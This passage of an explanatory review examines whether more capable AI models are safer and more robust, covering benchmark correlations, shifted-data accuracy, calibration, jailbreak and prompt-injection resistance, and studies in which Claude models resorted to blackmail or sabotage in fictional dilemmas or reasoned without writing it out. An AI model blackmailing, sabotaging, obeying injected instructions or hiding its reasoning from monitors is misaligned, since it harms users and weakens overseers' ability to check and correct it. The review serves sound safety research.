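| Three collections of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a chat model break its rules) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Adversarial changes to ImageNet images | −0.42 |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding harmful acts in text-based games) | −0.50 |
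| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks examined correlated closely with capability. The result for ImageNet-A agrees with the surveys of image classifiers, in which OOD accuracy also rose with ID accuracy. But a rank correlation can't show whether the gap closes, as the invented example above illustrates.

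#### Why past trends may not continue

The correlations describe finished models, which differ in much more than size. Developers of larger models may also have used better data or worked harder on safety, and if they stopped, the trend could stop too. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by valuing techniques that tie a safety property to scale, because they make further research on that property less necessary. A high correlation may therefore result from earlier robustness research, in which case it doesn't show that the research was unnecessary.

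Even if the trend continues, it may not solve the problem in time. In the Gaussian model, when the slope is below 1, the gap closes only near perfect accuracy, and hospitals and carmakers are already using the models that exist now.

The argument also depends on the quality of the benchmark. Ren and colleagues apply it only to benchmarks that meaningfully capture the safety property. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that most OOD benchmarks with accuracy on the line fail to expose reliance on spurious features. If they are right, a model could keep improving on these benchmarks while still relying on the same spurious features.

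The last row of Ren and colleagues' table shows that models with more general knowledge also have more dangerous knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that more capable models are safer overall, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that they are.

### Safety benchmarks in 2026

The models behind these correlations date from 2024 or earlier, but newer measurements confirm part of the pattern. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because the models' scores hardly differed or the answer format distorted them. Models still ranked much the same on ethics benchmarks as on capability tests, but more capable models tended to score worse on benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

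Two benchmarks can be correlated because of their format rather than their subject. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They found that whether two tests both used a language model to grade answers was a better predictor of similar model rankings than whether they covered the same subject. They also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. A high refusal score may therefore mean only that a model refuses often, much as a technique can raise effective robustness by making a classifier less accurate.

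Correlations based on a few models are especially unreliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Across seven models, two of the benchmark scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

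With that caution, their results also suggest that capability affects different properties differently. Models with higher scores on two knowledge tests tended to complete more retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60 across 20 models), but they tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models behave unsafely in areas such as cybersecurity, found almost no relationship between safe behaviour and users' ratings of general quality (a correlation of about 0.10), though its results varied widely between areas.

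Capability can also make models harder to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people or monitoring programs to read.

### General-purpose models on unfamiliar data

Outsiders often don't know what data general-purpose models were trained on, which makes the models' OOD accuracy hard to test. *OODBench* therefore looks for objects that image and text models match poorly to their names. It takes photographs from four public datasets, including two of street scenes for self-driving cars, and uses CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each image matches the name of an object in it. An image-name pair counts as hard if both models give the correct name a very low score or rank another name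 above it, and as simple if only one model does. Many of the selected objects are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form.

Ten vision-language models then answered whether each image contained the object and, separately, whether it did not. A model that always answered yes would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of six of the ten models.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple OOD pairs | Hard OOD pairs |
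|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2 | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

All ten models lost between 22 and 33 points on the hard pairs. Many of the errors were missed objects, which are the more dangerous kind for a self-driving car. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, detected 84% of objects in ordinary pairs but 41% in hard ones.

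Accuracy on ordinary pairs poorly predicted accuracy on hard ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.13 across the ten models. However, eight of the models were within 4 points of each other on ordinary pairs, so the comparison covered little variation in ability. Newer versions did not improve consistently. InternVL2.5 did better than InternVL2 on simple OOD pairs and slightly worse on hard ones, and the opposite was true of Qwen2.5-VL and its predecessor.

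These drops probably overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. An object that CLIP and BLIP-2 both fail to match may be small or partly hidden, and so hard for any viewer to recognize. *OODBench* has no human scores to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, whereas the question-answering tests did, and people lost only 3 points on Amazon reviews. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two similar models made little difference, changing the accuracy of four tested models by about 2 points at most.

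Prompting the models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 63.5% to 73.5% for Gemini and from 59.1% to 69.3% for InternVL2. GPT-4o did worse, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

#### Larger language models

Boglioni and colleagues' experiments on language inference compare model sizes more clearly. The table shows the accuracy of models fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each figure is an average over three runs, and guessing would score 50%.

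| Test | OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 94.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (a similar benchmark) | 78.6% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 74.1% | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS (sentences that expose superficial cues) | 51.4% | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS (sentences with similar words but often different meanings) | 50.6% | 49.7% | 69.6% |

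A model with eleven times as many parameters did better on MNLI and HANS but still scored around chance on PAWS. OLMo2 had the highest in-distribution accuracy and did much better on PAWS, but it did much worse on SciTail. General ability therefore tends to help but doesn't guarantee improvement on every shift.

Boglioni and colleagues also found no sign that results on different OOD tests were more strongly related in larger models, after allowing for ID performance. If greater capability brought general robustness, one might expect a model that did unusually well on one test to do well on the others too. The study covered only one task and models that are small by current standards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had likewise found that training data mattered much more than model size for language models' loss on text.

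### Specialist models

General web data may cover sketches and street scenes but contain little from medical laboratories. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 pretrained image networks on recognising five types of white blood cell. Some networks had been trained specifically on blood or tissue images, and others on general photographs. They left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features, using images from one dataset. They then tested the classifier on three other datasets, which differed in their scanners, stains and preparation. One of these datasets included smartphone photographs taken through a microscope.

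Sharma and Tapadiva scored the networks by F1 averaged over the cell types. F1 accounts for both missed cells and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1. In distribution, all 15 networks scored between 0.980 and 0.997. On the other datasets, they report drops of 34% to 72%. The table shows some of the networks and a small one they trained from scratch.

| Network | In distribution | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
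|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino (blood) | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom, small (blood) | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DinoBloom, large (blood) | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DINOv2, small (general) | 0.988 | 0.505 | 0.634 | 0.248 |
| DINOv2, large (general) | 0.991 | 0.555 | 0.588 | 0.315 |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

The large DinoBloom network had the highest in-distribution score but ranked only tenth of 15 on MLL23. This is the paper's most striking result, but it is selective, because the same network ranked first on Matek and fifth on Raabin. The test also used smaller images than DinoBloom's default, and the network ranked somewhat higher on MLL23 at the default size.

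The ID ranking was still unreliable in a wider comparison. Sharma and Tapadiva trained networks on each of the four datasets in turn and tested them on the other three. The best network in distribution lost first place in 8 of the 12 cases, and the median rank correlation was 0.45. The networks' ID scores were so close that some changes in rank were inevitable, but a hospital choosing between them couldn't use such close scores to identify the best network for its own slides either.

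Larger models weren't consistently better. The small versions of DinoBloom and DINOv2 beat the large ones on MLL23 but did worse on the other two datasets. Pretraining seems to have helped more, since every pretrained network beat the ResNet-18 on MLL23 and Raabin, although the ResNet-18 beat most of them on Matek.

Pretraining on similar images wasn't enough for robustness either. DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three of the other datasets, and this domain contamination should have helped it. But the classifier on top was trained on only one dataset, and could still rely on features that distinguished the cells only in that dataset. With the large DinoBloom network, the classifier correctly identified at most a fifth of the lymphocytes (a common type of white blood cell) under shift, and mistook others for neutrophils.

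An adjustment designed for the shift recovered a little of the loss. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the average values of the networks' features differed between datasets, so they recentred the features using unlabelled images from the new laboratory. Simple recentring made the results worse when the cell types appeared in realistic proportions, because neutrophils dominated the average. Giving each predicted cell type equal weight raised the score by 0.06 on average.

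The pattern is more uniform for satellite images. *EarthShift* (2026) tests eight models pretrained on satellite data on 11 tasks, with shifts that include new regions, periods and sensors. On average, the models did 15% to 20% worse out of distribution, whatever their size, architecture or training method. They were about as robust as general image models and models trained only on labelled data for the task.

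If every model loses the same percentage of its score under shift, better models will still do better under shift, but the gap between ID and OOD scores won't close. With a 17.5% loss, raising the ID score from 80 to 90 would raise the OOD score from 66 to about 74, and the gap would grow from 14 points to about 16. *EarthShift* is therefore evidence against the hope that more pretraining closes the gap, but not against improving ID performance. Similarly, the accuracy of general image models on ImageNetV2 rose between 2021 and 2025, but their effective robustness hardly changed.

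### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Amodei and colleagues also wanted models to detect when they were performing badly. One measure of this is calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The blood-cell classifiers were almost perfectly calibrated in distribution, with an average difference of 0.004 between confidence and accuracy. On other datasets, it was 0.35. A classifier with this error might be 90% confident about every cell but correct only 55% of the time.

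Adjusting the confidence with labelled images from the original dataset reduced the error only to 0.32. Using labelled images from the new dataset reduced it to 0.07, but a hospital that wants to avoid labelling its own slides would not have them.

Whether calibration improves with capability depends on how researchers measure it. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is the sum of two terms:

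Brier score = E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

In this formula, c is the model's confidence, a is how often answers given with that confidence are correct, and E is the average over all answers. The first term measures poor calibration, while the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model that is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, so the overconfident model gets a much better score. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score on exam questions, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

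A model could also protect its users by detecting inputs that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 versions of the same ResNet-50 network and reports that this ability eventually stops improving as ID accuracy rises. It uses 21 methods that score how familiar each image is and reject images that score too low. It measures success by the probability that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

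The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 among versions up to the ordinary network's accuracy and −0.08 among more accurate ones. The less accurate versions were mostly adversarially trained, so even the initial rise may reflect side effects of adversarial training. Among the more accurate versions, some training methods that raised accuracy also made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart inside the network. The decline was pronounced for some detection methods and absent for others.

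These results show that a better training recipe can raise accuracy without improving detection. Every version had the same architecture, so the results don't show what happens in larger networks. Earlier studies that compared different architectures found that more accurate networks were better at detection, so scale may still help.

### Adversarial inputs

In Ren and colleagues' study, scores on older tests of adversarial robustness mostly rose with capability. One such test added misspellings, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to ordinary language questions. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, about the same as the 0.62 for the original questions. However, more capable models tended to be slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks.

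Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on fixed test sets track capability more closely than scores on attacks optimised against a model. This doesn't explain all their results, because scores on a fixed collection of human-written jailbreaks also correlated negatively with capability (−0.31). Another explanation is that the older tests measure whether a model can find the correct answer despite a distraction, and a more capable model should be better at this. Resisting a jailbreak depends on whether the model refuses, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to refuse.

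For images, the negative correlation came from 63 adversarially trained classifiers. Those that resisted attacks better often had lower ordinary accuracy. The correlation therefore shows little about how scale affects classifiers trained in the usual way.

Wang and colleagues provide more recent results for language models on prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads while working contains instructions from an attacker. The table gives the share of attacks that failed for smaller and larger models from the same developer.

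| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B: 32% | Llama 3.1 70B: 35% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano: 94% | GPT-4.1: 87% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: 89% | GPT-4o: 90% |
| Amazon | Nova Lite: 88% | Nova Pro: 60% |
| Mistral | Mistral Nemo: 34% | Mistral Large: 81% |

Mistral's larger model was the only one that was much more resistant to attacks than its smaller counterpart, and Amazon's larger model was much less resistant. GPT-4.1 nano resisted more than twice as many attacks as Llama 3.1 70B, so something other than size must matter a lot. Across the 18 models with complete results, the rank correlation between resistance and scores on a difficult science test was only about 0.3. The percentages are rough because Wang and colleagues ran each model once and excluded invalid answers, which were more than half of the answers from at least one model.

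*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compares attacks on ten leading models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often when a model scored higher on knowledge questions in the same language (a correlation of −0.47). After the researchers subtracted the average for each model and each language, the correlation was only −0.03. A model was therefore no harder to attack in languages where it scored unusually well. But subtracting the averages also removes the overall differences between models, so this result can't show whether stronger models resist attacks better.

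### Trained conduct

Accuracy results don't show whether a model's good conduct carries over to new situations, because a model may recognise the right action and still not take it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with older Claude models that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma worked as well on the test with a small fraction of the data, and gave better results in the audits. Pretraining also matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models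 with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on documents they learned from beforehand. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape its alignment.
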